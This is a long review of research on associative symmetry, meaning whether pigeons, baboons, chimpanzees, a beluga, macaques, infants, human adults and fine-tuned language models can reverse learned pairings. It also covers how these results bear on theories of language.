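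There can also be errors in the other direction. Sidman and colleagues mention two early pigeon studies, Hogan and Zentall's and a smaller one from 1966, that offered statistical evidence of symmetry, but the earlier review counts every bird in both as a failure. Researchers who accept any backward association as symmetry will count a higher percentage of animals as showing it than those who require the backward association to be as strong as the forward one.

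The training procedure makes the largest difference to the results. Seven studies in the earlier review used the traditional procedure, which always shows the sample in the same place and gives the animals no extra training to prepare them for reversal. Only the two rat studies found any sign of symmetry, and both results have other explanations. Researchers found symmetry more often when they varied or controlled where the stimuli appeared, or also trained animals to match items to themselves. In her later review, Lionello‐DeNolf found the strongest evidence in experiments that used this identity training and showed the stimuli one after another. A pooled percentage therefore depends heavily on which procedures researchers chose, and the lower figure in the later review doesn't mean that the animals were less able.

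Chartier and Fagot report that Lionello‐DeNolf judged only seven of the 40 studies in her two reviews to be clearly positive with no obvious alternative explanation. Five of the seven tested pigeons and two tested sea lions. None tested primates, although one of the failed studies included two chimpanzees with long experience of using symbols for objects. In all seven successful studies, the animals received other training besides A-to-B, such as identity training or, for one sea lion, practice at reversing other pairs.

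Navarro and Wasserman call such additions "associative scaffolding" and report that even these results do not always replicate. Two later experiments confirmed that identity training helps pigeons, but two others conflicted with that finding.

### What learning speed revealed in baboons

None of the seven clear successes shows whether an animal forms a reverse association from A-to-B training alone. Chartier and Fagot tested this with 20 Guinea baboons, using an improved version of Hogan and Zentall's design. The baboons lived in groups and could enter booths with touch screens whenever they liked. A chip in each baboon's arm identified it, and the program resumed where that baboon had stopped. The baboons were trained in only one direction on the new shapes, but they had done matching tasks before and may have had two-way training then.

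In each trial, a baboon touched a white shape at the top of the screen, which then disappeared, and two other shapes appeared below. Touching the correct one earned a few grains of wheat, and touching the wrong one turned the screen green for three seconds. The baboon trained on two pairs in blocks of 40 trials until it got at least 80% right on each pair within one block. Then the shapes swapped roles, so those that had been choices appeared at the top. The baboon now got food for choosing the original partner in the consistent version, or the other shape in the inconsistent version. Every baboon took both versions, with different shapes in each. Twelve started with the consistent version and eight with the inconsistent one. The researchers assigned the shapes at random so that an unusually easy pair could not favour one condition across the group.

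In the first test block, the baboons scored 54.1% in the consistent condition and 45.6% in the inconsistent one, a small but statistically significant difference. The difference in learning time was much larger. On average, they needed 42 blocks (about 1,700 trials) to learn the consistent pairs and 77 blocks (about 3,100 trials) to learn the inconsistent ones.

Some baboons were much faster learners than others, so Chartier and Fagot compared each animal's test with its own training:

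log₂(number of test blocks ÷ number of training blocks)

A value of +1 means the test took twice as long as the training, and −1 means it took half as long. The average was −0.57 in the consistent condition (about a third fewer blocks than in training) and +0.80 in the inconsistent condition (about three-quarters more). The two averages differed significantly from each other, though neither differed significantly from zero. If the baboons had treated the reversed pairs as new, the two conditions should have taken equally long.

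Most of the effect came from the pair each baboon had learned better in training. For that pair, the baboons scored 66% in the first block of the consistent condition and 32.5% in the first block of the inconsistent one. On the first consistent trial with that pair, 17 of the 20 baboons chose correctly, before they could have learned the answer from rewards. In the inconsistent condition, they took about 14 blocks to reach 50%.

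These figures probably overstate the reverse association. The two pairs appeared equally often, so if the baboons averaged 54.1% overall and 66% on the better-learned pair, they must have scored about 42% on the other one. They tended to choose the shape from the better-learned pair even when it was wrong. Chartier and Fagot reject such a preference as the explanation because the scores on the other pair did not differ significantly from chance. A moderate preference could still account for part of the 66%, but it can't explain the difference between the two conditions, since a baboon that always chose the same shape would score 50% in both. The comparison between conditions is therefore better evidence than the striking first-trial result.

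A score of 54.1% would have looked like a failure in 1982, when two of Sidman and colleagues' monkeys scored 55% and 52%. Those monkeys may not have had a reverse association (the two baboons in the same study scored below 50%), but a test of five animals could easily have missed an effect of this size. However, similar comparisons of learning speed in pigeons have given weak or negative results. One experiment with 20 pigeons found slightly faster learning of consistent pairs, but only after extra training, and another with 12 found no difference even with identity training. The evidence for a reverse association after A-to-B training alone therefore comes mainly from these 20 baboons.

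The baboon result also bears on the tests of language models, though this is a comparison between separate experiments. Berglund and colleagues compared the probabilities of correct and random names straight after training, much as the first test block measured the baboons. Their method could not have detected a reverse association that only made later learning faster.

No baboon reversed its pairs as well as it had learned them, which would have meant scoring about 80% in the first test block and finishing there. D'Amato and colleagues had suggested that associations became more bidirectional over the course of evolution, with humans closest to symmetry. Chartier and Fagot propose instead that baboons and humans both store that A came before B and that A and B go together. In their account, knowing that the two go together is enough to get from B to A, but a baboon may have trouble using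 this knowledge when the familiar order is gone and the shapes have moved to new places on the screen. People also need to know the order, since someone who has learned to say "good morning" doesn't conclude that "morning good" is equally acceptable. The experiment can't distinguish between these accounts, because a weak reverse association would produce the same scores as a strong one that the baboon only sometimes manages to use.

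## How reliable is symmetry in human adults?

Researchers usually compare animals and language models with human adults, who are assumed to reverse learned associations easily. Adults do form reverse associations, even in a task that penalises them for it. But much of the older evidence came from procedures that may have taught or suggested the reverse direction, and the strength of the effect still depends on task details.

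### Flaws in the earlier human studies

In *Associative symmetry* (2022), Chartier and Fagot surveyed 37 human studies and concluded that only three truly demonstrated symmetry. Only one of the three, with five participants, suggested that people form reverse associations spontaneously. Human studies usually report success, and Chartier and Fagot objected to how researchers had obtained it, so their count doesn't mean that participants in the other 34 studies failed.

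Navarro and Wasserman describe the two flaws that the survey found. In most of the studies, the sample was still visible when the comparisons appeared. A participant who chooses B while A is on the screen can look from B to A as easily as from A to B, so the trial may train both directions. The children in Sidman and Tailby's study learned their Greek letters this way. In the baboon experiment, the sample disappeared before the comparisons appeared, so the baboons faced a stricter test than the children.

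The other flaw was that the instructions in many studies implied that the pairs were reversible. For example, asking people to learn which pictures "go together" gives them a reason to ignore which one came first and where it appeared, and pigeons get no such hint.

Three out of 37 human studies is a lower proportion than the seven out of 40 animal studies that Lionello‐DeNolf judged clearly positive, but the two counts were based on different criteria. In the studies that didn't meet those criteria, the animals had mostly failed, while the people had mostly passed under conditions that made their success hard to interpret.

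### A task that penalises symmetry

The survey included a 2020 study by Navarro and Wasserman, who replied in 2025 with two new experiments on 60 adults recruited online. Participants learned to match 12 pictures of hard-to-name objects with 12 complex colour patterns, divided between two networks. Every picture appeared equally often as a sample and as a comparison, and participants saw a "correct" or "error" message after every choice. The instructions did not suggest that anything was reversible.

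In a two-way network, each pair held in both directions. In a one-way network, it held in only one. Here is part of Navarro and Wasserman's example, with O for an object, P for a pattern, and an arrow from each sample to its correct choice:

P7 → O6 → P6 → O5 → P5 → O8

Reversing a learned pair is always wrong in this task. On a conflict trial, the sample is P5 and the choices are O8, which is correct, and O5. The participant has also learned to choose P5 when O5 is the sample, so anyone who has formed the reverse association will be tempted to choose O5. On a no-conflict trial, the sample is P7 and the choices are O6, which is correct, and O5. O5 and P7 are never a correct pair in either order, so a reverse association gives no reason to choose O5. Symmetry should therefore cause extra mistakes on conflict trials. Those mistakes could cost participants money, because those who scored above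 average earned a $3 bonus on top of their $8.

One group learned a two-way and a one-way network. The two-way network might have encouraged them to assume that all the pictures came in pairs, so a second group learned two one-way networks. In the second experiment, a third group also learned two one-way networks, but without overlap. The sample appeared for one second, and the choices appeared one second after it disappeared.

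| Group | People | No-conflict trials correct | Conflict trials correct | People who did better on no-conflict trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One two-way and one one-way network | 20 | 81% | 55% | 19 |
| Two one-way networks, with overlap | 20 | 71% | 54% | 19 |
| Two one-way networks, one-second delay | 20 | 75% | 58% | 18 |

The difference was 17 percentage points in the groups with only one-way networks, with or without the delay, so the effect does not depend on seeing the sample and the choices together. It was 26 points in the group that also learned a two-way network. That group got 92% of its two-way trials right. All three groups learned more slowly on conflict trials. With the delay, the odds of a correct answer grew from one block of 60 trials to the next by a factor about 12% smaller on conflict trials than on no-conflict trials.

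The trial counts help explain why the conflict scores are close to 50%. In each half of the session, P5 shares 12 trials with O5 and 12 with O8, whereas two pictures that are never a correct pair share only four. Someone who learned only which pictures often appear together would do well on no-conflict trials and get about half the conflict trials right. The participants did slightly better than that, so they seem to have learned the pairs well and their direction rather poorly. This is good evidence of a reverse association, although it comes from mistakes, and the experiment never asked anyone to work backwards on purpose.

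In the 2020 version, 12 people did better on the two-way network than on the one-way network, and better on no-conflict trials than on conflict trials. Four pigeons showed neither difference, but an effect as weak as the baboons' could have gone undetected in such a small group.

Navarro and Wasserman suggest that people may have had an advantage because they knew one of the two choices was always correct. After an error, they could infer that the other choice was right, and so learn about both pictures on every trial. If so, adding more choices should weaken symmetry in people, since they could no longer infer the right answer from an error. The experiments did not test this.

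### Which changes of procedure matter?

*Questioning robustness of a human proto-symbolic capacity* (2026), a later preprint, found human symmetry less robust. It reports three experiments with 165 adults, the first aiming to replicate symmetry and the other two to test its robustness. The results were positive overall, but minor changes to the standard procedure greatly weakened the evidence for symmetry. The preprint attributes this to the assumptions a task leads people to make about what they should learn, and recommends keeping verbal instructions to a minimum. Aix-Marseille University's *SymBa*, the project behind Chartier and Fagot's survey, had already concluded in 2022 that symmetry was "far from being a hallmark of human cognition".

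The preprint also questions whether there is any gap between humans and other species, but the disruptions alone can't settle that. People still showed symmetry with the standard procedure, which most animals fail, and an animal might fail for reasons unrelated to the changes that disrupted the human results.

Other changes have made little difference. *Symmetry and Stimulus Class Formation in Humans* (Beurms, Traets and colleagues, 2017) adapted a procedure designed for pigeons. Participants saw two pictures in the centre of the screen, half a second apart. They pressed the space bar if they thought the pictures matched and waited if they did not, and they learned which pairs matched by gaining or losing points.

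Beurms and colleagues ran three versions with 24 people in each. In the first, training also rewarded people for matching each picture to itself. In the other two, it did this for only half of the pictures, and for the rest it rewarded pressing when the second picture was different. The test then reversed the trained pairs and gave no feedback:

| Version | Presses on reversed matches (out of 8) | Presses on reversed non-matches (out of 8) |
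|---|---|---|
| Same-picture matching for all pictures | 6.04 | 0.50 |
| Same-picture matching for half, first arrangement | 6.75 | 0.83 |
| Same-picture matching for half, second arrangement | 6.25 | 1.33 |

Of the 55 people who mastered the training, 52 responded in line with symmetry. They had never seen the two pictures of a pair at the same time, so overlap can't explain their success.

But the instructions before the test told participants to expect new combinations, asked them to press whenever they thought they should, and promised a better chance of winning cinema tickets for correct answers. Participants could therefore notice that a new combination was an old one in reverse and decide to treat it the same way. The experiment shows that people will reverse a pair when they have to make a decision about it, but they may have worked out the reversal during the test.

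*Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*, a brain-imaging study, suggests that people can also reverse learned pairs without such a prompt. Participants learned pairs in one order and then took an implicit test in a scanner. Wrong pairings produced surprise signals in the brain in both the trained and the reversed order. The journal's editors called the human evidence solid.

### Recalling word pairs backwards

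Memory researchers have tested reversal with pairs of words. People study a pair such as "candle – river", then see one of the words and try to recall the other. This is closer to how Berglund and colleagues tested language models, because people have to produce the missing word.

In 1962, Asch and Ebenholtz argued that people store a learned pair of words as a single unit, which they can recall equally well starting from either word. One word may still be harder to recall than the other, but they attributed this to the word being less available, meaning harder to bring to mind at all. The competing view is that people form two independent links, one in each direction.

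*Associative asymmetry in probed recall of serial lists* (Kahana and Caplan, 2002) reports that people recall pairs of meaningful words almost equally well in both directions. This could be because each pair is stored as a single link, or because it is stored as two separate links that happen to be equally strong. *Associative symmetry and memory theory* (Kahana, 2002) therefore examines whether people succeed on the same pairs in both directions. Suppose someone studies ten pairs and recalls six forwards and six backwards. If each pair has a single link, the two sets of six should be almost the same, whereas if it has two unrelated links, only three or four pairs would probably appear in both sets.

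Caplan and colleagues (2006) report that forward and backward recall of a pair are correlated nearly as highly as two tests in the same direction. Kahana acknowledges that some researchers doubt the method of testing the same pair twice. Popov and colleagues (2019) note that the few cases of unequal recall don't necessarily count against a single two-way link, because one word may be more available or have more existing associations than the other. They propose that people form a single link only for arbitrary pairs. For words related in meaning, they think people keep separate forward and backward links that can differ in strength, as the Psychonomic Society's *Why we don’t serve “cheese and macaroni”* explains.

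Direction also matters more in other kinds of list. Kahana and Caplan found that recall was better forwards than backwards when people had studied groups of three words or longer sequences. Similarly, most people can name the letter after Q faster than the letter before it. *Associative Asymmetry in S-R vs R-S Recall of Double-Function Lists* (1965) used lists in which each word was the cue in one pair and the answer in another, much like the pictures in Navarro and Wasserman's one-way networks. This made the two words in every pair equally available, but backward recall was still significantly poorer. Each word's two partners could compete in memory, but this should have affected both directions equally if the links were equally strong.

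A sentence in a model's training text is also a sequence, so people's recall of sequences may be a better standard for language models than their recall of isolated pairs. By that standard, some forward advantage is normal. But people in these studies were only somewhat worse at backward recall, whereas Berglund and colleagues' models almost never recalled a newly learned fact backwards. The comparison is limited because the experiments were separate and used very different material, and because people can rehearse a pair in either order while they study it.

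### People and language models on the same task

Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*, gave both kinds of learner the same statements. They invented rankings of five famous Americans by skill at chess, for example:

Lincoln > Einstein > Roosevelt > Presley > Kennedy

The participants learned only about neighbours in the ranking, by judging whether statements such as "Einstein is worse at chess than Lincoln" were true or false. The two names in each pair always came in the same order. Each of the four pairs had one statement with "better" and one with "worse", and participants saw each of these eight statements 20 times, with feedback. The test gave no feedback and added statements with the names reversed ("Lincoln is better at chess than Einstein") and statements about people who were not neighbours.

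Of the 72 participants, 54 learned the statements well enough for Han and McClelland to analyse their test results. By the end of training, these 54 got about 97% of the statements right. Their overall test scores averaged 90.4% when the ranking put Einstein above Presley, as most people would expect, and 85.8% when it put Presley above Einstein. They also did well on the reversed statements.

The models were DeepSeek 67B Chat and two versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on the same statements, they got every trained statement right but were at chance on the reversed ones. They passed 90% accuracy after about 35 repetitions, compared with ten for people. On the whole test, which included the trained statements, they averaged 78.5% and 72.8% for the two kinds of ranking.

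This is the most direct evidence that people reverse newly learned facts better than fine-tuned models do. It somewhat exaggerates the difference, because leaving out the 18 people who learned poorly raised the human average, whereas every model had mastered the training. Han and McClelland also say that prior expectations influenced the models more than they influenced the people, but the evidence for that is thin. Putting Presley above Einstein lowered scores by about 6 points for the models and 5 for the people, and the drop was statistically significant only for the models, which contributed far more data.

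The task also required more than symmetry, because reversing a statement meant changing "worse" to "better" as well as swapping the names. The experiment doesn't show which of these steps the models failed at.

The failure of Han and McClelland's models is still surprising, because the question contained both names. Calderon and colleagues' multiple-choice test also gave both names, and reversal was no harder there. But that test used facts from pretraining, while Han and McClelland's models had learned eight new statements by answering "true" or "false". A model could learn to answer those eight correctly without learning anything that would help it with a new statement.

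Many participants seem to have managed this by making a ranking in their heads, although nobody had told them to. In a questionnaire afterwards, 37 of the 54 said they had relied heavily on a ranking during the test, and 29 said they had done so while learning. People who used a ranking scored about 10 percentage points higher on average than those who didn't, and took roughly the same time over every kind of statement. The others took longer over reversed statements than over trained ones, which suggests they were working out the reversal when they needed it.

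Language models could also use a ranking if given one. Llama 3.1 70B judged almost all the statements correctly when its prompt listed the five names in order. When the prompt contained only the individual statements needed for each question, it did about as well as people. When the prompt repeated all the training statements five times, the three models did better than after fine-tuning but worse than people, even when they could write out their reasoning. These models date from around 2024, and newer ones would probably do better with the statements in the prompt. The fine-tuning result is less likely to be out of date, since the much newer Qwen-3.5 4B failed in much the same way.

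## Does symmetric inference need language?

People have language and usually reverse the pairs they learn, though the evidence that they reverse them is weaker than it once seemed. Most of the animals that psychologists have tested have neither ability. Psychologists have built theories on three possible explanations. Language may produce symmetry, symmetry may be one of the things that make language possible, or both may come from the same kind of practice. Choosing between these theories requires studying learners whose language is missing, limited or unusual, such as infants, people with very little speech, animals that have learned symbols and, more recently, language models.

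### Three theories of where symmetry comes from

In Horne and Lowe's naming theory, symmetry depends on words. In *On the origins of naming and other symbolic behavior* (1996), they describe how a child learns to name things. The child first learns to respond as a listener, for instance by looking at a cup when someone says "cup", and then learns to repeat words. A child who keeps repeating "cup" while looking at cups will eventually say it on seeing one. Because children hear their own voices, saying "cup" also makes them look for cups, just as hearing a parent say it does. Horne and Lowe call this two-way relation between object and word "naming".

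*A Neurocomputational Approach to Trained and Transitive Relations in Equivalence Classes* describes two ways a child could use names to pass a symmetry test. The child may give both stimuli the same name. If the green patch and the vertical line are both "zogs", seeing the line makes the child say "zog" and look for the other zog. The child may instead give them different names and join the names in a phrase, such as "green goes with up". Either way, a learner that can't name the stimuli should fail the test.

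Sidman regarded equivalence as a basic capacity from which naming develops. In his theory, equivalence comes directly from reinforcement. The sample, the correct choice and anything else that plays a positive part in a rewarded trial can join the same class. Species may have this capacity to different degrees, and an animal that has it may still fail if the training or the test is unsuitable.

Relational frame theory, which Hayes and colleagues developed, treats symmetry as a learned skill. A child learns to say "ball" on seeing a ball and to find the ball on hearing "ball", then does the same with hundreds of other things. Eventually the child treats a new pair as reversible after learning it in only one direction. Language provides much of the practice because people constantly go from words to things and back, so language and symmetric inference develop together.

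The theories make different predictions about learners with little or no language:

| Theory | Infants who cannot yet name things | People with very little speech | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming theory | Fail | Fail, unless they can name the stimuli | Fail |
| Relational frame theory | Fail, unless they have had enough two-way practice | Depends on their practice | Fail without two-way practice |
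| Sidman's theory | Can pass | Can pass | Can pass if the species has the capacity and the conditions are right |

Sidman's theory is the hardest to disprove, because a supporter can always blame a failure on the conditions. Naming theory is easier to disprove in principle, since one clear success by a learner that can't name anything would refute it. But it is hard to be sure that a learner can't name anything, and people can name things silently. Harnad (1996), in *Experimental Analysis of Naming Behavior Cannot Explain Naming Capacity*, raised a more general objection to the theory, that studying how people behave when they name things does not explain what makes them able to do it.

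### People with little speech

If equivalence depends on language, children with a severe language impairment should still fail equivalence tests well past the age of two. Devany, Hayes (of relational frame theory) and Nelson tested this in 1986. According to Barnes and colleagues, the children with intellectual disabilities who had language formed equivalence classes, whatever their age, and those without language did not. Devany and colleagues urged caution in interpreting the result. A child who hasn't learned to talk may also have trouble with attention or memory, or with sitting in front of a set of pictures and choosing one.

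Carr, Wilkinson and colleagues got a different result in *Equivalence classes in individuals with minimal verbal repertoires* (2000). In the first of two studies, three people with severe intellectual disabilities and very little speech learned to choose the right picture when they heard a word, saw a printed letter or saw an abstract form. All the training went in this direction. In the test, they saw a picture and had to choose the matching letter or form, which requires symmetry. They also had to match the word to the letter, which requires going forward from the word to the picture and then backward to the letter. All three people passed immediately. In the second study, one of two people had a positive result.

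Four successes out of five are more informative than Devany and colleagues' failures, because someone can fail a test for many reasons unrelated to language. The successes show that equivalence doesn't require "well-developed" language, as Carr and colleagues put it, but leave open whether it requires some. The training in the first study included a spoken word for each picture, so the participants knew the names at least as listeners, and people who say very little aloud may still be able to repeat a word to themselves.

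Another approach is to teach names to children who have failed the test and see whether they then pass. Barnes and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Dugdale and Lowe in which young children passed soon after learning to name the stimuli. *Naming, the formation of stimulus classes, and applied behavior analysis* (1996) reports a 1992 finding by Eikeseth and Smith that children with autism may form equivalence classes after learning one spoken name for all the members of a class.

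These results show that names can help, but not that symmetry depends on them, and it is unclear which part of the task they help with. In *Naming of Stimuli in Equivalence Class Formation in Children*, Granerud and Arntzen (2021) worked with two four-year-olds, Pete and Joe, who had failed to learn one of the trained relations in 600 trials. Each boy practised naming in two ways, with a shared name for the members of a class and with a separate name for each stimulus. Pete practised shared names first and passed the equivalence test on his second attempt. He then practised separate names with other stimuli and passed on his first attempt, but by then he had already been through the whole procedure. Joe practised separate names first and then learned all the trained pairs, but he still failed the equivalence test. Naming may therefore have helped Joe learn the pairs but not the untrained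 relations.

Psychologists have long argued about whether symmetric inference needs language, but there is little evidence. *Naming*, a systematic review, includes 13 studies that used naming to explain how people group stimuli. Only two tested equivalence classes. The other 11 tested categories, for example by giving each of six stimuli the name "zog" or "vek".

### Infants who cannot yet talk

Infants can provide a cleaner test, because their lack of speech is normal for their age. In *Is symmetry inference an essential component of language?*, Chartier and Rey (2020) work out what each combination of results from infants and animals would mean:

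| | Infants reverse pairs before they have language | People reverse pairs only after they have language |
|---|---|---|
| Animals do not reverse pairs | Symmetry could be a prerequisite for language | Symmetry is a bias that language produces |
| Animals reverse pairs | Symmetry could be one building block of language, but is not enough for it | Symmetry is independent of language |

Even the top-left result would not prove that language requires symmetry. As Chartier and Rey point out, proving this would typically require suppressing symmetric inference and showing that doing so impaired language.

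Kabdebon and Dehaene-Lambertz reported in 2019 that infants of about five months do reverse pairs. They played the infants three-syllable nonsense words. Words that began with a repeated syllable, such as "babagu" and "didito", came before a picture of a fish. Words whose first and last syllables matched, such as "lotilo" and "fudafu", came before a lion. In the critical experiment, 34 infants then saw the picture before hearing the word. Electrodes on their heads recorded a different brain response when the word did not fit the picture. Kabdebon and Dehaene-Lambertz concluded that the infants had inferred the reverse relation, and described the ability as "a building block for human cognition".

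Chartier and Rey object that the infants had already learned the reverse relation during training. Each pair appeared 12 times in a row, so an infant heard a fish word, saw the fish, heard another fish word, and saw the fish again. The gap between pairs was 733 milliseconds, shorter than the 980 milliseconds between a word and its picture. A pair of blinking eyes was supposed to separate the pairs, but infants are good at picking up regularities in a sequence, and a fish word regularly followed the fish. Twelve pairs in a row contain 11 reversed pairs, and a short random mixture at the end of training added about three more that fitted the training and about three that did not. In total, the infants had experienced the correct reversal about 14 times and the incorrect one about three times.

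With those numbers, an infant who learned only which items tend to follow which would also be surprised by a wrong word after the fish, so the experiment can't show whether infants infer symmetry. Chartier and Rey recommend repeating it with longer gaps between pairs and a fully random order.

When they wrote this, they knew of no other study of symmetry in infants who could not yet talk. A year later, Imai and colleagues compared infants with chimpanzees. *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference* cites their study as evidence that eight-month-old infants immediately reverse a learned association, while chimpanzees struggle to. The study's title calls this tendency a prerequisite for word learning, which corresponds to the top-left result in the table.

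If the result holds, it is a serious problem for naming theory, because an eight-month-old does not yet name things aloud. It is less of a problem for relational frame theory, because infants may have had plenty of practice with two-way relations by that age. Parents show a toy and say its name, then say the name and show the toy. Infants of this age have also heard speech all their lives, so "before language" in these studies means before talking.

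### Animals that have learned symbols

Some chimpanzees have learned to communicate with lexigrams, abstract shapes that stand for objects. In 1980, researchers reported that two of these chimpanzees could sort the lexigrams for particular foods and tools under the lexigrams for "food" and "tool", although nobody had taught them those matches. This looked like equivalence, but the study did not formally test for it.

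Dugdale and Lowe, whose work on children had supported naming theory, formally tested two lexigram-trained chimpanzees for symmetry in 2000. The animals had long matched lexigrams to objects and objects to lexigrams. They learned new pairs of colours and shapes, then had to reverse them. One chimpanzee took the test with unrewarded probes and scored at chance. The experimenters then rewarded correct reversals and added trials in which the animals matched items to themselves, but both chimpanzees scored at chance and started making many more mistakes on the pairs they had already learned.

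The failure is hard to interpret because of those mistakes and because the experimenters didn't vary or control where the stimuli appeared. Still, years of using symbols did not give these chimpanzees a general habit of reversing whatever they learned. This fits easily with naming theory, since choosing a lexigram is not the same as saying a word and hearing oneself say it. It is harder to explain with relational frame theory, because the chimpanzees had practised many relations in both directions.

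According to *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*, the chimpanzee Ai, who learned numerals and symbols for colours and objects, did no better at first and needed separate training in each direction. She improved gradually over repeated rounds of training and testing, but so did another chimpanzee that had learned no symbols, so Ai's symbols may not have been what helped her.

*Spontaneous establishing of cross-modal stimulus equivalence in a beluga whale* (Murayama, Suzuki and colleagues, 2017) reports much better results from Nack, a 28-year-old male beluga at an aquarium in Japan. Nack learned to touch the sign ">" with his snout when he saw a bucket and "O" when he saw a boot. The experimenters then showed him a sign and let him choose between the two objects. He was right on 80% of the trials with ">" and 83% of those with "O", where chance was 50%. He received no fish for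 correct choices in this reversed test, and he got both signs right from the first trial. The experimenter wore tinted goggles to hide his gaze from Nack, and a colleague watched for other cues.

An animal evidently does not need human language to pass a test like this one. But Nack, the whale, had already passed a symmetry test with two other objects, a swimming fin and a mask, and Murayama and colleagues acknowledge that this may have taught him that such relations are reversible. The sea lion that reversed new pairs had also practised with other pairs.

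Nack had another advantage, which matters more for naming theory. In earlier studies, he had learned to make a different call for each of the four objects, such as a short, low-pitched sound for the bucket. He had also learned to choose the right object when he heard a recording of one of his calls. This two-way link between object and call is very close to what Horne and Lowe mean by naming. Later in the experiment, he made the correct calls in response to the signs more often than chance, without any training. Perhaps he passed the symmetry test by "naming" the sign and then looking for the object with the same name. His success is good evidence against the idea that only humans can pass such a test, but a supporter of naming theory could reasonably say that it fits the theory.

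### Brain scans of humans and macaques

All these tests require the animal to do something, and an animal might know the reverse relation without acting on it. In *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*, Van Kerkoerle and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by looking for signs of surprise in the brain. They gave 31 people and two macaques the same pictures of objects and the same invented French-sounding words. The people watched three short videos on three successive days, each with 24 pairings. Of the four word-picture pairs, two always had the word first and two the picture first, so that neither order would be surprising in itself.

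In the scanner, 70% of the trials repeated the learned pairs. Another 10% kept the learned order but used the wrong partner. The remaining 20% reversed the order, half with the right partner and half with the wrong one, so the test gave no information about which reversals were correct. A stronger response to the wrong partner than to the right one on reversed trials would mean that the brain had learned the relation in both directions.

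The human brains showed this response in both directions, with no significant difference between the two directions. After the first three days, the macaque brains showed no response to wrong partners in either direction. After two more weeks, with about 960 further presentations of each pair, they responded to wrong partners in the learned order, mainly in visual areas. They did not respond when the order was reversed, and the difference between the two directions was significant in some visual areas.

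Spoken words may not have suited the macaques, or the macaques may not have been paying attention, so the second experiment used abstract shapes as labels and made the size of the reward depend on the object. Three macaques, one of them from the first experiment, learned the pairs in three days. The response to wrong partners appeared only for pairs with the higher reward, and again only in the learned order. A further 24 people also reversed the shape pairs, though the effect was weaker than with spoken words. Afterwards, people rated the reversed pairs as almost as familiar as the originals, although the originals had appeared seven times as often in the scanner.

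The human results suggest that reversal does not depend on language alone. If it did, one would expect the response to be confined to the language areas of the left hemisphere, but it extended across both hemispheres and included areas involved in mathematics and other demanding tasks. Two language areas responded to wrong partners only when the labels were spoken. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues conclude that several human brain networks can handle symbols, and that language is not the source of them all. This fits the results, but the participants were adults who had been talking for decades and could have named the shapes silently. Scans also can't show which of the areas active during a task are necessary for it. Testing people who have lost their language after a stroke would be more direct.

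The journal's assessment called the macaque evidence "necessarily incomplete" because differences between humans and macaques in learning and life experience are hard to measure. The study had only four macaques, and its statistical analysis treated each scanning run as a separate observation for the monkeys but each person as one observation for the humans. The monkey results are therefore reliable for these four animals but are weaker evidence about macaques in general. With so few animals, the experiment could also have missed a reverse association as weak as the one found in baboons.

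Van Kerkoerle and colleagues reply that a lifetime of human experience can't be the whole explanation, because five-month-old infants reverse pairs too. But that evidence comes from the infant experiment that Chartier and Rey criticised. The van Kerkoerle team's own design is much less open to the same criticism. Each new pair appeared six times in a row on the first two days, so words and pictures also alternated, but at least three seconds separated one pair from the next, compared with a tenth of a second between the two members of a pair.

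The monkeys also heard French radio and television every day, and their keepers spoke French. Hearing a lot of speech was evidently not enough to make them reverse the association between a word and a picture.

### What language models add

Language models are a far stronger test of whether exposure is enough. They have processed more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and they have learned to use language fluently, which the monkeys never did. Yet Berglund and colleagues' models almost never reversed a newly trained fact, and neither did the much newer Qwen-3.5. If exposure to language were sufficient for symmetric inference, these models should have succeeded. (This compares separate experiments, since nobody gave the models and the monkeys the same test.)

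The failure is evidence only about whether language is sufficient for symmetric inference. Whether language is necessary depends on whether learners without it can make the same inference.

The models' failure is somewhat hard to explain under relational frame theory, which holds that experience with facts stated in both orders should generalise to new facts. Ordinary text states many facts in both orders. A supporter could answer that the theory is about learners who act and see the results, and that predicting text is a different kind of experience.

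Naming theory is easier to reconcile with language models' failure to reverse statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". In Horne and Lowe's account, a child sees a cup, says "cup", hears the word and looks at the cup again. A model that learns from text alone has no cup to look at, and during fine-tuning it produces no words of its own to respond to. The theory gives no reason to expect such a model to reverse the statement, so the failure doesn't refute it.

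According to one part of the theory, people can link two stimuli with a phrase such as "green goes with up". The results from the models make it unclear why someone who has learned this phrase should be able to recall "green" from "up", since the models learned many such sentences and could recall them only from the beginning. Chartier and Rey suggest a possible answer. They think that adults, who readily name the stimuli in an experiment, probably repeat the names in their heads, and that this turns a one-way association into a two-way one. Someone who silently repeats "green, up, green, up" also experiences "up, green", just as the infants experienced the fish followed by a fish word.

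A closer equivalent for a language model would be to read a new fact, restate it in its own words, and then train on the restatement. Since models can reverse a statement in the prompt, some restatements could put B before A. The model might then answer the reverse question, but only after training in that direction, so its success would not count as symmetry. If adults rehearse pairs as Chartier and Rey suggest, some of their successes may not count either.

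## Can matching each item to itself produce symmetry?

Pigeons that learned A-to-B pairs along with identity training, in which they matched each item to itself, have often reversed the pairs, while pigeons that learned only the pairs have not. A similar addition to a language model's training text raised its score on reversed facts from almost zero to about 50%. Identity training gives no practice at getting from B to A, so it isn't obvious why it helps. In both cases it works only under certain conditions, which give some idea of the reason.

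### What an animal treats as the same stimulus

In 1986, Iversen, Sidman and Carrigan trained monkeys on identity matching, always with the sample on the centre key and the choices on the two side keys. They then moved the sample to the left key and the choices to the other two. The pictures and the rule for earning food stayed the same, but the monkeys' accuracy fell to chance. The monkeys had learned to respond to pictures in particular places, so location was part of the "functional stimulus", the psychologists' term for whatever an animal actually responds to.

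Location matters to pigeons too. *A successful search for symmetry (and other derived relations)* (Urcuioli, 2015) describes birds that learned to match lines with the sample in the centre, but whose accuracy fell almost to chance when the sample appeared at the side. Barros, Galvão and Fontes (1996) used the locations themselves as stimuli, teaching a monkey to press one lit key after another on a panel of nine. If the correct key had been to the left of the sample in training, the monkey went left again in the reversed test, away from the original sample key, which was now the correct choice.

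These results strengthen the doubt about Sidman and colleagues' symmetry test, which also moved the pictures to different keys. An animal may fail a reverse trial because it sees a picture on a different key as a new stimulus.

Lionello-DeNolf and Urcuioli made pigeons less dependent on the sample's location by showing it on the left key in half the training trials and on the right key in the other half. When the sample moved to the centre key, the pigeons still got about 80% of trials right, compared with 93% on the side keys. In 2002, they trained 12 pigeons this way to match colours to lines, then tested whether the birds could match the lines to the colours. The pigeons chose the correct colour only 49% of the time, no better than chance, so location can't be the only obstacle to symmetry.

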